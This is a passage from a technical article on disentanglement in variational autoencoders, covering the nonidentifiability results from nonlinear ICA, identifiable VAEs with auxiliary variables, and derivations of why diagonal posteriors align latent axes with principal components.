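$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

If $x_1$ is a person's height and $x_2$ their weight, $g$ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. Starting with weight instead gives a second independent pair, weight and the person's height percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs keep all the information in the data, so independence gives no reason to choose one over the other. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call it absurd that any observed variable would count as an independent component by this criterion.

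One can also apply an arbitrary transformation before starting, and afterwards give each component any distribution one likes. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that a solution can therefore match the distributions of the true sources exactly without recovering the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed how to build families of such solutions and concluded that there are always infinitely many unless one limits the mixing functions. They also showed that, in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and meets some further assumptions. Even this strong restriction leaves the rotational ambiguity that prevents labelling the axes.

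Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. This seems a fair description of the mathematics, and Locatello and colleagues call their result perhaps unsurprising. They say the new part is the explicit construction of two codes in which every coordinate of one depends on every coordinate of the other. Their version also applies more directly to VAEs. The basic ICA model has as many sources as measurements and no noise, whereas the theorem transforms only the code and so allows an image of any size and a noisy decoder.

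The theorem covers only factorised priors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for other priors. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that Darmois's construction produces independent components even when the true sources were dependent, which partly supports that expectation. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a deep latent-variable model is unidentifiable under any prior that does not depend on an additional observed variable, so correlating the prior's coordinates is not enough to make the model identifiable.

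### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility result holds for arbitrary generative models when the learner sees only samples of $x$. Anyone applying it to a particular VAE trained on particular images has to check both conditions. Locatello and colleagues state that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real generative processes may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

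To recover the true factors, a method needs an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The data must also be such that the solutions it reaches match those factors. PCA usually meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only if the true factors lie along its axes.

A limited decoder is one possible source of such a bias. In the uniform square example, the second decoder has to reverse the bending as well as produce the images, which may require a larger network or more training. A preference for simple decoders could then favour the original factors. Under $N(0, I)$ this preference helps much less, because the decoder's first layer can absorb a rotation without getting larger. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that the Gaussian priors of most deep models make the problem even worse, and this difference between the two priors is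 one practical reason to agree with them.

Researchers have tried to state such restrictions on the decoder precisely. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that, under suitable sparsity conditions, the sources are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each, even with an ordinary unconditional prior. Gresele and colleagues instead require small changes in different sources to move the observations in perpendicular directions. Equivalently, the columns of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the mixing function with respect to the sources, must be perpendicular. They show that this excludes a large class of the known counterexamples, but this does not prove that only the true sources remain.

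The theorem also concerns likelihoods, and equal likelihoods don't guarantee equal ELBOs when the encoder is restricted. The transformation $f$ usually turns a diagonal Gaussian posterior into a distribution that is neither diagonal nor Gaussian, which a standard encoder can't represent. Some researchers go further and argue that diagonal posteriors restore identifiability, a claim the impossibility theorem neither proves nor refutes.

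### Adding an observed variable

Khemakhem and colleagues take another way out, which is to give the model more than samples of $x$. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) receives a second observed variable $u$ with each data item. It could be a class label, the time of a recording or a previous frame of a video. The prior becomes

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i|u),$$

so the coordinates are independent for each value of $u$, but their distributions change with $u$. The decoder does not receive $u$.

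A linear example shows why this helps. Suppose, as in the paper, that two Gaussian coordinates have mean 0 and variances $u$ and $u^2$. At $u = 1$, both variances are 1, and a 45° rotation is undetectable. At $u = 2$, the variances are 2 and 4, and the same rotation produces coordinates with a covariance of −1, which violates the assumption of independence given $u$. A different mixing matrix could preserve the variances 2 and 4 at $u = 2$. But the decoder has to undo the mixing without knowing $u$, so a single matrix must work for both values, and only matrices that reorder and rescale the axes do.

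With a nonlinear decoder, the result needs more values of $u$ and several other conditions:

- The data item is the decoder's output plus independent noise. Gaussian noise qualifies.
- The decoder never maps two different codes to the same output.
- For each $u$, every coordinate follows a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. It has $k$ adjustable parameters per coordinate, so $k = 2$ if both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian change with $u$.
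- There are at least $nk + 1$ values of $u$ at which the parameters differ enough. Precisely, the differences from one reference value must span all $nk$ dimensions of the parameter space. A model with ten axes and $k = 2$ needs at least 21 such values.

Under these conditions, the data determine the model up to a linear mixing of certain functions of the coordinates (for a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, $z_i$ and $z_i^2$). If $k \geq 2$ and the functions involved are smooth enough, there is no mixing, and only the order of the axes and a separate transformation of each remain undetermined. The axes can still be labelled in this case, because an axis that represents head angle on a stretched scale still represents head angle.

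The exceptions matter when using class labels as $u$. If the coordinates are Gaussian and $u$ changes only their means, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the linear mixing can't be reduced to a reordering. Rotating all the class means together leaves each class a Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance. The requirement on the parameters also means $u$ has to affect every factor. Suppose $u$ is the decade of a photograph. Fashion might change the distribution of hair length between decades, but if the distribution of head angles stays the same, the theorem gives no guarantee.

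Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data. They generated sources in 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, with a different distribution in each segment, and mixed them with a neural network. The segment number served as $u$. They paired each recovered coordinate with the true source it matched best and averaged the correlations. With five sources, the iVAE scored above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a related method did not recover the sources well. The experiment supports the theory, but the researchers generated the data to satisfy its assumptions, which photographs may not satisfy.

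Common practice also departs from the theorem's assumptions. A VAE with a passive axis breaks the condition on the decoder, because codes that differ only on that axis produce the same image. Even with unlimited data, training is guaranteed to find the true parameters only if the encoder can represent the true posterior exactly, which the diagonal Gaussian encoder in the experiments generally can't do. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the result covers discrete data after they found an error in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to decoders that treat each pixel as a yes-or-no outcome, including those in all the models that Locatello and colleagues trained for their 2019 paper.

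Time can play a similar role without a separate label. Darmois's construction assumes that data items are independent draws from one distribution. In a time series, sources that are independent of each other must also be independent across time lags, which constrains any solution much more. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that this constraint is enough to identify the sources when they depend strongly enough on their own past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian. Someone training a VAE on video can therefore use a constraint that unrelated photographs do not provide. An ordinary VAE that treats the frames as unrelated does not use it.

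Labelling a few items is a more direct way to bring in outside information. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets. The fluid-flow experiments of Jacobsen and Duraisamy agree with this.

### What this means for a label

A good fit and a factorised prior are never sufficient evidence for labelling a VAE's axes. If a VAE reconstructs faces accurately and its codes follow a factorised prior, its developers still cannot conclude that axis 3 is head angle, because a model in which every axis mixes head angle with hair length can have the same fit and the same prior. This is true of every factorised prior, however good the fit and however much data there is.

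Penalties on statistical dependence don't repair the argument. Several VAE variants penalize total correlation, which measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from having independent coordinates. Even if training reduces the total correlation to zero, the theorem applies to that distribution as it would to a prior, so infinitely many thoroughly mixed codes also have zero total correlation.

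Traversals and annotated images are better evidence because they add a person's judgement of what changed, which the training images don't contain. If moving axis 3 turns the head and changes nothing else, across many starting images, then "head angle" accurately describes that axis in that trained model, even though equivalent models with mixed axes exist. But the label may not carry over to the next training run, even one that reaches the same likelihood. Expecting it to carry over requires a reason why training favours these axes over the alternatives, and the best-studied candidate is the diagonal posterior.

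## Why does a diagonal posterior select the PCA axes in a linear VAE?

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, we can derive the exact posterior, its best diagonal approximation and the resulting ELBO by hand. Rotating the latent space leaves the likelihood unchanged but usually makes the exact posterior harder for a diagonal Gaussian to match. The ELBO is therefore highest when the latent axes lie along the principal components of the data, except where two components have equal variance.

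### Probabilistic PCA and its free rotation

Probabilistic PCA is the statistical model behind a linear VAE. It draws a code $z$ from $N(0, I)$ and generates a data item as

$$x = Wz + m + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $m$ is the mean of the data. Column $j$ of $W$ is the change in $x$ that a step of 1 along latent axis $j$ produces. If the data are images, each column is itself an image, which the decoder adds in a larger or smaller amount.

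Under this model, the data follow a Gaussian with covariance $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. Replacing $W$ with $WR$, for any rotation $R$, leaves this covariance as it was, because $WRR^\top W^\top = WW^\top$. The solution with the highest likelihood therefore contains a free rotation. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, restate it from the original analysis by Tipping and Bishop:

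$$W = U_d\,(\Lambda_d - \sigma^2 I)^{1/2}\,R, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n-d}\sum_{j=d+1}^{n}\lambda_j.$$

Here $n$ is the number of measurements in each data item and $d$ is the number of latent axes. The columns of $U_d$ are the first $d$ principal directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_d$ has the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of the data along them on its diagonal. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the average variance along the remaining $n - d$ principal directions. The likelihood determines which subspace the decoder uses, but $R$ can mix the principal directions within that subspace in any way.

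### When is the exact posterior diagonal?

The exact posterior $p(z|x)$ is a Gaussian whose covariance is the same for every data item:

$$S = \Big(I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}W^\top W\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse of $S$, the precision matrix $P = S^{-1}$, is easier to work with. The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of columns $i$ and $j$ of $W$, so $P$, and therefore $S$, is diagonal only when the columns of $W$ are perpendicular. If two columns overlap, for instance because both brighten the same pixels, a bright image could come from a high value on either axis. Given such an image, a higher value on one axis makes a high value on the other less likely, so the two values are correlated in the posterior.

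At the maximum-likelihood solution, the precision matrix simplifies to

$$P = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}R^\top \Lambda_d R.$$

If the variances $\lambda_j$ all differ, this matrix is diagonal only when $R$ is a signed permutation. That leaves $2^d \cdot d!$ solutions instead of a continuum, which is 8 for two latent axes and about 3.7 billion for ten. Moving from one solution to another only reorders the axes and flips some of their signs, so a label given to an axis in one solution still applies to the matching axis in another.

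Every $R$ gives the same $\log p(x)$, so the ELBO depends on $R$ only through the divergence between the approximate and the exact posterior. An encoder with a diagonal covariance can make this divergence zero only when $R$ is a signed permutation, so the global maximum of the ELBO aligns each latent axis with one principal component.

### A worked example

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the data have variances 9 and 2 along the two principal directions the model keeps. When the latent axes are aligned with these directions, the columns of $W$ have lengths $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ and 1. The posterior precisions are then 9 and 2, so the posterior variances are 1/9 and 1/2. On average, the code carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(9 \times 2) \approx 1.45$ nats of information about a data item.

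Now rotate the latent space by an angle $\theta$ and let the decoder undo the rotation. The precision matrix becomes

$$P_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 9\cos^2\theta + 2\sin^2\theta & 7\sin\theta\cos\theta \\ 7\sin\theta\cos\theta & 9\sin^2\theta + 2\cos^2\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

The encoder can still output the correct mean, because a linear encoder can absorb the rotation. Its covariance is the problem. For a diagonal posterior with variances $D_1$ and $D_2$, the divergence from the exact posterior is

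$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j P_{jj}D_j - \sum_j \ln D_j - \ln\det P - d\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D_j$ to zero gives $D_j = 1/P_{jj}$. With these variances, the first sum equals $d$, and what remains is the price of the rotation:

$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\prod_j P_{jj}}{\det P}.$$

The determinant is 18 at every angle. The product of the diagonal entries is $18 + \tfrac{49}{4}\sin^2 2\theta$, so the penalty is

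$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\Big(1 + \tfrac{49}{72}\sin^2 2\theta\Big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1 + 0.68\sin^2 2\theta\big)$$

nats per data point.

| Rotation | Diagonal entries of $P$ | Off-diagonal entry | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9.00 and 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 8.53 and 2.47 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 7.25 and 3.75 | 3.03 | 0.21 |
| 45° | 5.50 and 5.50 | 3.50 | 0.26 |

At 45°, the exact posterior has a variance of about 0.31 on each axis and a correlation of about −0.64 between them, so its contours are narrow ellipses that lie diagonally across the axes. The best diagonal Gaussian has a variance of 0.18 on each axis, because a wider one would put too much probability outside these ellipses. The loss of 0.26 nats is substantial, at about 18% of the information in the code, even though reconstructions from the posterior mean would not reveal the rotation.

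For two axes with precisions $a$ and $b$, the same steps give

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{(a-b)^2}{4ab}\sin^2 2\theta\Big).$$

Only the ratio $a/b$ matters, and at the maximum-likelihood solution it equals the ratio of the data's variances along the two principal directions, because the noise variance cancels out. Lucas and colleagues point out that, with a Gaussian decoder, changing β in a β-VAE amounts to changing the noise variance and the learning rate. So in the linear model β can't move the preferred axes, but it can make an axis passive. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 1$ and β = 3, the effective noise variance of 3 exceeds the variance of 2 along the second principal direction, and the best decoder ignores that direction.

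### The general penalty

The derivation of the penalty works for any number of axes, and Lucas and colleagues obtain the same expression in their appendix. The penalty is never negative because, by Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries.

Dividing each entry $P_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}$ gives a matrix $C$ with ones on its diagonal. Then $\det P = \det C \cdot \prod_j P_{jj}$, so the penalty is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det C$. The eigenvalues of $C$ are positive and their average is 1, because they add up to the sum of the diagonal. Their geometric mean can't exceed their average, so $\det C \leq 1$ and the penalty is never negative. It is zero only when every eigenvalue is 1, which makes $C$ the identity and $P$ diagonal. Any rotation that leaves a correlation in the exact posterior therefore has a positive penalty.

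### Equal precisions

If both precisions are instead 9, then $P = 9I$, and $R^\top P R = 9I$ for every rotation $R$. The penalty is zero at every angle, so it doesn't determine the axes any more than the likelihood alone did. In the decoder, rotating two perpendicular columns of equal length gives two more perpendicular columns of the same length.

Kumar and Poole (2020) state in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* that a posterior with independent coordinates keeps them independent under every rotation if and only if it is Gaussian with all variances equal. If all the variances differ, only signed permutations keep the coordinates independent. For probabilistic PCA, they express the condition through the decoder, where some freedom to rotate remains unless all the columns of $W$ have different lengths. If only two of ten columns have the same length, those two axes can rotate into each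 other while the other eight stay fixed.

Kumar and Poole note that a factorised non-Gaussian posterior would, in general, remove the freedom to rotate. It would not help here, where all the precisions are equal, because the exact posterior is spherical and an approximate posterior of any shape matches it equally well before and after the rotation.

Passive axes are a common example of the exception. Their columns in $W$ are zero, so each has a precision of exactly 1. They can therefore rotate freely among themselves, which is harmless because nobody would try to label them.

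Nearly equal precisions matter more in practice. With precisions of 9 and 8, the penalty at 45° is about 0.0017 nats, 150 times smaller than in the worked example. The optimum is still unique up to signed permutations, but such a small penalty barely steers training toward it. Two principal components with similar variances may therefore end up mixed in a model whose loss is practically at its minimum.

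### Can training get stuck at the wrong angle?

Training could miss the unique optimum if the ELBO had many other local maxima. Lucas and colleagues prove that, for a linear VAE with a single diagonal covariance shared by all data points, the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. At any stationary point, the encoder's mean is exact. If the columns of $W$ are not perpendicular there, a small rotation towards perpendicular columns leaves the likelihood unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the point is a saddle rather than a maximum.

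In the worked example, the penalty curve is flat at exactly 45°, so the rotation receives no gradient there, but the penalty falls on either side. A run that starts close to 45° may stay near that angle for a long time before it moves away. Jacobsen and Duraisamy found that their models with learned priors stopped at 45°, and suspected that the KL term has a true local minimum there. Under the linear theory, the models could instead have been in a flat region that training leaves slowly, but their decoders were nonlinear, so the theory might not apply to them.

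The scale of each axis is also fixed at the optimum, because stretching an axis changes the KL term. The order of the axes is easy to recover, as Lucas and colleagues point out, because the squared length of the column for component $j$ is $\lambda_j - \sigma^2$. Someone who trains a linear VAE twice can therefore match the axes of the two models, apart from sign, by sorting them by column length.

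Linear models without these properties are much less specific about their axes:

| Linear model | Changes of axes that the optimum leaves open |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, without noise in the code | Any invertible mixing |
| Autoencoder with suitable regularisation | Rotations |
| Probabilistic PCA, or a VAE with a full posterior | Rotations |
| VAE with a diagonal posterior, all variances different | Signed permutations |

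Lucas and colleagues add that their results about uniqueness and local maxima no longer hold in general if the encoder is nonlinear, even when the decoder stays linear. The loss of uniqueness seems to affect the encoder's weights more than the latent axes. The ELBO still reaches $\log p(x)$ only when the exact posterior is diagonal, so the best decoder must still have perpendicular columns. A more serious limit is that a nonlinear encoder could introduce new local maxima. In their experiments with linear decoders, none of the more complicated encoders did better than the linear one.

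### Why perpendicular columns are not enough

Rolínek and colleagues used a different argument to derive perpendicular columns, based on how a VAE distributes noise over its axes. The same three researchers later called that argument's link to PCA technically incomplete in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021), because perpendicular columns do not have to be principal directions.

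A decoder whose reconstructions have variances 9 and 2 along their principal directions can have two perpendicular columns at 45° to those directions. The reconstructions have variance 5.5 along each column, so if the latent means have variance 1, both columns have length $\sqrt{5.5}$ and the latent means on the two axes must have a correlation of 0.64. Probabilistic PCA rules out this decoder because the decoder's $WW^\top$ has the wrong variances, but an argument that shows only that the columns are perpendicular does not rule it out.

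Zietlow and colleagues close the gap with a theorem about a simplified loss. They fix the reconstructions from the latent means, require the latent means on each active axis to have variance 1, and minimise only the extra squared error caused by noise in the code. They also fix the KL term, which they replace with an approximation that is accurate when the posterior variances are small. At the minimum, each latent axis corresponds to one principal direction.

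The example shows why. If $s_j$ is the length of column $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ the noise variance on axis $j$, the extra error is

$$s_1^2\sigma_1^2 + s_2^2\sigma_2^2.$$

Fixing the KL term fixes the product $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$ at some value $c$. The error from noise is then smallest when both axes contribute equally, with a minimum of $2\sqrt{s_1^2 s_2^2\,c}$. The product $s_1^2 s_2^2$ is $9 \times 2 = 18$ when the columns lie along the principal directions and $5.5^2 = 30.25$ when they are at 45°, so the minimum error is about 30% larger at 45°. By Hadamard's inequality again, the principal directions give the smallest product.

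Because the contributions are equal, the noise variance on each axis is inversely proportional to the squared length of its column, so axes with longer columns are more precise. The theorem assumes that the noise variances on all the axes differ, which excludes the exception for equal precisions.

For a linear VAE, the result of Lucas and colleagues is stronger because it covers the complete ELBO and lets everything vary at once. The theorem of Zietlow and colleagues is more informative about the cause. It holds the reconstructions fixed, so the noise alone aligns the axes. The match with PCA therefore can't be attributed to ordinary reconstruction error, which any autoencoder can reduce by using the directions in which the data vary most.

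### Do trained linear VAEs reach these axes?

Lucas and colleagues trained linear VAEs with various numbers of latent axes on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, learning the noise variance as well. The final ELBO was essentially indistinguishable from the highest likelihood that probabilistic PCA can reach. This is indirect evidence that the axes aligned with the principal components, since a large rotation between components with clearly different variances would have left a gap. It doesn't rule out mixing among components with similar variances, which would lower the ELBO only slightly.

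These runs used an exact formula for the ELBO, which is available only in the linear case. In a model with 200 latent axes, the usual training on sampled codes converged more slowly and finished at 939.3, against 950.7 with the exact formula. Both runs used all 1,000 images at every step, so the difference comes only from the noise in sampling the codes. This shortfall of 11 is far larger than the 0.26-nat difference for the two axes in the worked example, so noisy training could plausibly stop before such small differences affect individual pairs of axes.

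Kumar and Poole measured how far the codes inferred by a VAE were rotated from the true codes. They generated 4,000 two-dimensional points from a model $x = \nu(Wz) + \text{noise}$, in which the columns of $W$ had lengths 2 and 1. In one version, $\nu$ was the identity, which makes the model probabilistic PCA. In the others, it was a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. They trained 420 VAEs per setting, for between 500 and 100,000 steps, and plotted the final ELBO against the rotation. With a diagonal posterior covariance, the solutions converged to a single one as the ELBO rose, up to the order and sign of the latent axes.

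Gradient descent can also favour certain axes on its own, because of how the program stores the parameters. To control for this, Kumar and Poole multiplied the encoder's parameters by random rotations, drawn afresh for each run and then kept fixed. They noticed that the optimiser alone could make the solutions somewhat more uniform without these rotations, so using them makes the diagonal covariance a more convincing explanation. Most of their plot concerns runs that stopped early, and the angles of those runs show that a unique optimum implies little about a model that has not reached it.

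Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, compares linear VAEs with diagonal and full posteriors on Gaussian data whose true parameters are known. Both kinds of model fitted the data equally well and recovered the principal directions and their variances, but the latent axes lined up with those directions only when the posterior was diagonal. With full posteriors, each axis pointed in an arbitrary direction within the same subspace. Because the models fitted equally well, the comparison cleanly isolates the effect of the diagonal form.

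The diagonal models took notably longer to train. Allen attributes the delay to the time the axes need to rotate into place, since a diagonal model has to reach one of a finite number of solutions, while a full-covariance model can stop at any of infinitely many. The penalty formula is consistent with this explanation. Fitting the data can improve the ELBO by many nats, but the last few degrees of rotation improve it very little. In the worked example, a model that is still 5° off loses only 0.01 nats per data point. The loss of a linear VAE can therefore seem to have converged while its axes are still rotating.

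### Principal directions and true factors

Allen also proves that if a linear VAE with a diagonal posterior matches the distribution of data from a linear Gaussian model, it identifies the data's independent components up to order and sign, provided their variances differ. These components are not necessarily the factors that generated the data. Suppose a step in the first true factor moves the data by $(2, 0)$ and a step in the second moves them by $(1, 1)$. These directions are not perpendicular, so they can't both be principal directions. The VAE's axes end up rotated by about 32° relative to the true factors, and the first axis gets 72% of its variance from the first factor and 28% from the second.

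Allen calls this rotation immaterial because it doesn't affect the distribution of the data, but it is what makes the axes hard to name. If the two factors were head angle and hair length, a perfectly trained linear VAE would learn the same two axes in every run, but neither axis would correspond to head angle.

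## How far does the alignment carry over to nonlinear decoders?

In 2018, Burgess and colleagues conjectured that a β-VAE finds latent components that contribute by different amounts to the reconstruction, and they suspected that the diagonal posterior was responsible. Rolínek and colleagues supported the conjecture with a theorem the following year. Their result for nonlinear decoders is local. Near the code of each image, training favours a decoder for which steps along different latent axes change the image in perpendicular directions. If the decoder is linear, a step along an axis changes the image in the same way at every code, so alignment at one code implies alignment at all of them. That effect can vary from code to code in a nonlinear decoder, so a local result doesn't automatically justify a label for the whole axis.

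### Active axes, passive axes and the cost of noise

Rolínek and colleagues analyse the loss that programs actually minimise. They assume that training has reached what they call the polarized regime, in which every latent axis is either passive, and ignored by the decoder, or active, with a posterior variance far below 1. Only the active axes then contribute to the KL term. On an active axis, $\sigma_j^2$ is negligible next to $-\log\sigma_j^2$, so the KL term shrinks to

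$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\big(\mu_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

They checked this approximation on five datasets, each with a small and a larger number of latent axes. In every case it stayed within 3% of the exact KL term for at least the last 90% of training.

The next step splits the reconstruction error. Write $\varepsilon$ for the noise that the encoder adds to the mean code $\mu$, and $g$ for the decoder. If decoding the noisy codes gives $g(\mu)$ on average, then

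$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(\mu+\varepsilon) - x\|^2 = \|g(\mu) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|g(\mu+\varepsilon) - g(\mu)\|^2.$$

A plain autoencoder also has the error $\|g(\mu) - x\|^2$. The other term comes entirely from the noise. When the noise is small, the decoder is nearly linear around $\mu$, so $g(\mu+\varepsilon) - g(\mu)$ is approximately $J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the decoder Jacobian at $\mu$, with columns $c_j$. Because the noise on each axis is independent of the rest, the error from noise is

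$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_j \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2.$$

### The theorem

Suppose we hold the reconstructions from the mean codes and the KL term fixed. As in the linear case, this fixes the product of the noise variances. We can still choose the individual variances within that constraint and rotate the latent space around each code, provided that the encoder and decoder adjust to match. For a single code with $d$ active axes, the best choice follows from two inequalities.

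1. The average of several positive numbers is at least their geometric mean. Applied to the contributions of the axes, this gives
$$\sum_j \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2 \;\geq\; d\,\Big(\prod_j \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/d},$$
with equality when every axis contributes the same amount of error.
2. What remains is to minimise the product of the column lengths. By Hadamard's inequality, this product is at least the product of the singular values of $J$, the factors by which $J$ stretches space along its own principal directions. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the singular values. The two products are equal exactly when the columns are perpendicular.

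The full theorem is about minimising the sum of the logarithms of all the images' noise errors, with one KL budget shared across the dataset. Every local minimum is global, and at each one the columns of every Jacobian are perpendicular. The logarithm isn't part of the VAE's loss. Rolínek and colleagues add it because it lets them describe all the minima exactly, and they admit that this makes the argument indirect. A corollary without the logarithm covers a single image with its own KL budget.

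The value of β doesn't appear in the theorem, but it affects whether the assumptions hold. In the experiments, a very small β made the alignment negligible, while a very large one left fewer active axes than factors.

The words "by accident" in the paper's title refer to the diagonal covariance. Rolínek and colleagues assume that VAE designers adopted it mainly because it is convenient to compute, and did not intend it to align the axes with anything.

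### A worked decoder

Their example is a linear decoder that turns two latent coordinates, $x$ and $y$, into a three-pixel image. Its matrix has columns $(4, -3, 5)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$, with squared lengths 50 and 3, so the error from noise is $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$. For a fixed product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$, the minimum error is $2\sqrt{150}\,\sigma_x\sigma_y \approx 24.5\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$, reached when $50\sigma_x^2 = 3\sigma_y^2$.

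If we rotate the latent space by 45° and let the decoder undo the rotation, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. The images stay the same, but the smallest possible error from noise rises to about $52.4\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$. (The paper writes these minima with a factor of $e^{-C}$, where its own constraint implies $e^{-C/2}$, but the slip doesn't affect the comparison.)

The original axes aren't quite the best, because the two columns have an inner product of −4. A further turn of about 5° makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the minimum to $2\sqrt{50\cdot 3 - 4^2}\,\sigma_x\sigma_y \approx 23.2\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$.

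| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Smallest error from noise | Extra KL for the same error, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rotation | 50.3 and 2.7 | $23.2\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$ | 0 |
| Original axes | 50 and 3 | $24.5\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$ | 0.06 |
| Original axes turned by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | $52.4\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$ | 0.82 |

The last column shows how much the KL term would grow if a badly rotated model shrank $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ enough to match the noise error of the best one. The increase is the logarithm of the factor by which $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ shrinks. This is the penalty already derived for linear VAEs, in the limit of small posterior variances.

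### Can the columns be perpendicular everywhere?

The theorem allows the latent space to rotate around each code independently of every other code, which a real network can't do. If a smooth change of coordinates acts as a pure rotation around every point, it must be the same rotation everywhere. If a decoder requires a rotation of 10° in one region and 40° in another, the latent space must also stretch somewhere, which changes how the codes are distributed.

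Even with stretching, a solution may not exist. Perpendicular columns impose $d(d-1)/2$ conditions at every code, while a change of coordinates provides only $d$ functions. That is enough for two or three axes, but ten axes give 45 conditions and only 10 functions, so a dataset that curves in a complicated way may have no coordinate system whose directions are perpendicular everywhere. The decoder could not then reach the minimum in the theorem, so it seems safer to treat the theorem as describing a pressure on the decoder than as predicting where training ends up.

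### How perpendicular are the columns in trained models?

Rolínek and colleagues measured the effect with a quantity they called the distance to orthogonality. For each image, they decomposed the decoder's Jacobian to find the directions in latent space that the decoder stretches most and least. They then compared the matrix of these directions with the nearest signed permutation matrix and averaged the difference over images. The distance is 0 if the directions coincide with the latent axes.

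They trained β-VAEs, ordinary VAEs, plain autoencoders and β-VAEs with a full posterior covariance. They used dSprites, two standard sets of small images, and an artificial dataset of 50,000 points from a square, mapped nonlinearly into six dimensions by a random network. Their disentanglement score resembles MIG but measures how well each axis predicts a factor.

| Dataset and measure | β-VAE | VAE | β-VAE, full posterior | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
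|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, distance | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| dSprites, disentanglement | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 | – |
| Bent square, distance | 0.18 | – | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Bent square, disentanglement | 0.73 | – | 0.42 | 0.59 | – |
| MNIST, distance | – | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST, distance | – | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.11 |

The full-posterior β-VAE is the most informative control because it differs from the β-VAE only in its covariance. It did no better than a plain autoencoder on distance, so the rest of the VAE apparently produces no alignment by itself.

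The distances are easier to judge as angles. The dSprites models have five latent axes. If the misalignment were spread evenly over them, a distance of 0.76 would put each direction about 20° from its axis, compared with about 45° for the full posterior and 49° for a random decoder. On MNIST, the ordinary VAE's distance of 1.59 corresponds to about 38°, and a random decoder's to about 51°. The diagonal posterior clearly improves the alignment, but on real images the axes remain far from the theorem's ideal. A disentanglement score of 0.33 is also too low to justify naming the axes.

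Among separate runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, those with a smaller distance tended to have a higher disentanglement score. The runs lasted 10, 30 or 50 passes through the data, so some of this correlation may reflect how long each model trained.

Another experiment tested the exception for equal column lengths, using data from a flat rectangle and making both networks linear. When the sides were in the ratio 1.5 to 1, the average distance was 0.01 and the disentanglement score was 0.98. At 1.2 to 1, the figures were 0.20 and 0.76. For a square, they were 0.49 and 0.51, and the rotation was different in each run. Linear ICA could have found the sides of the square from the shape of the distribution, but the β-VAE relies on differences in variance.

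### Other likelihoods and other covariances

The argument so far assumes squared error and noise small enough to treat the decoder as linear. Kumar and Poole cover a wider class of models by expanding $\log p(x|z)$ to second order around the posterior mean. If $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $z$, the best unrestricted posterior covariance $S$ satisfies

$$S^{-1} = I - \frac{1}{\beta}H.$$

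Many decoders use piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Such a decoder is flat between its kinks, so its own second derivatives vanish almost everywhere. With Gaussian pixels of variance $\tau^2$, the formula then becomes

$$S^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\tau^2}J^\top J,$$

which is the formula for the linear VAE with the Jacobian $J$ at each image in place of the fixed matrix $W$. The posterior is diagonal when the columns of $J$ are perpendicular.

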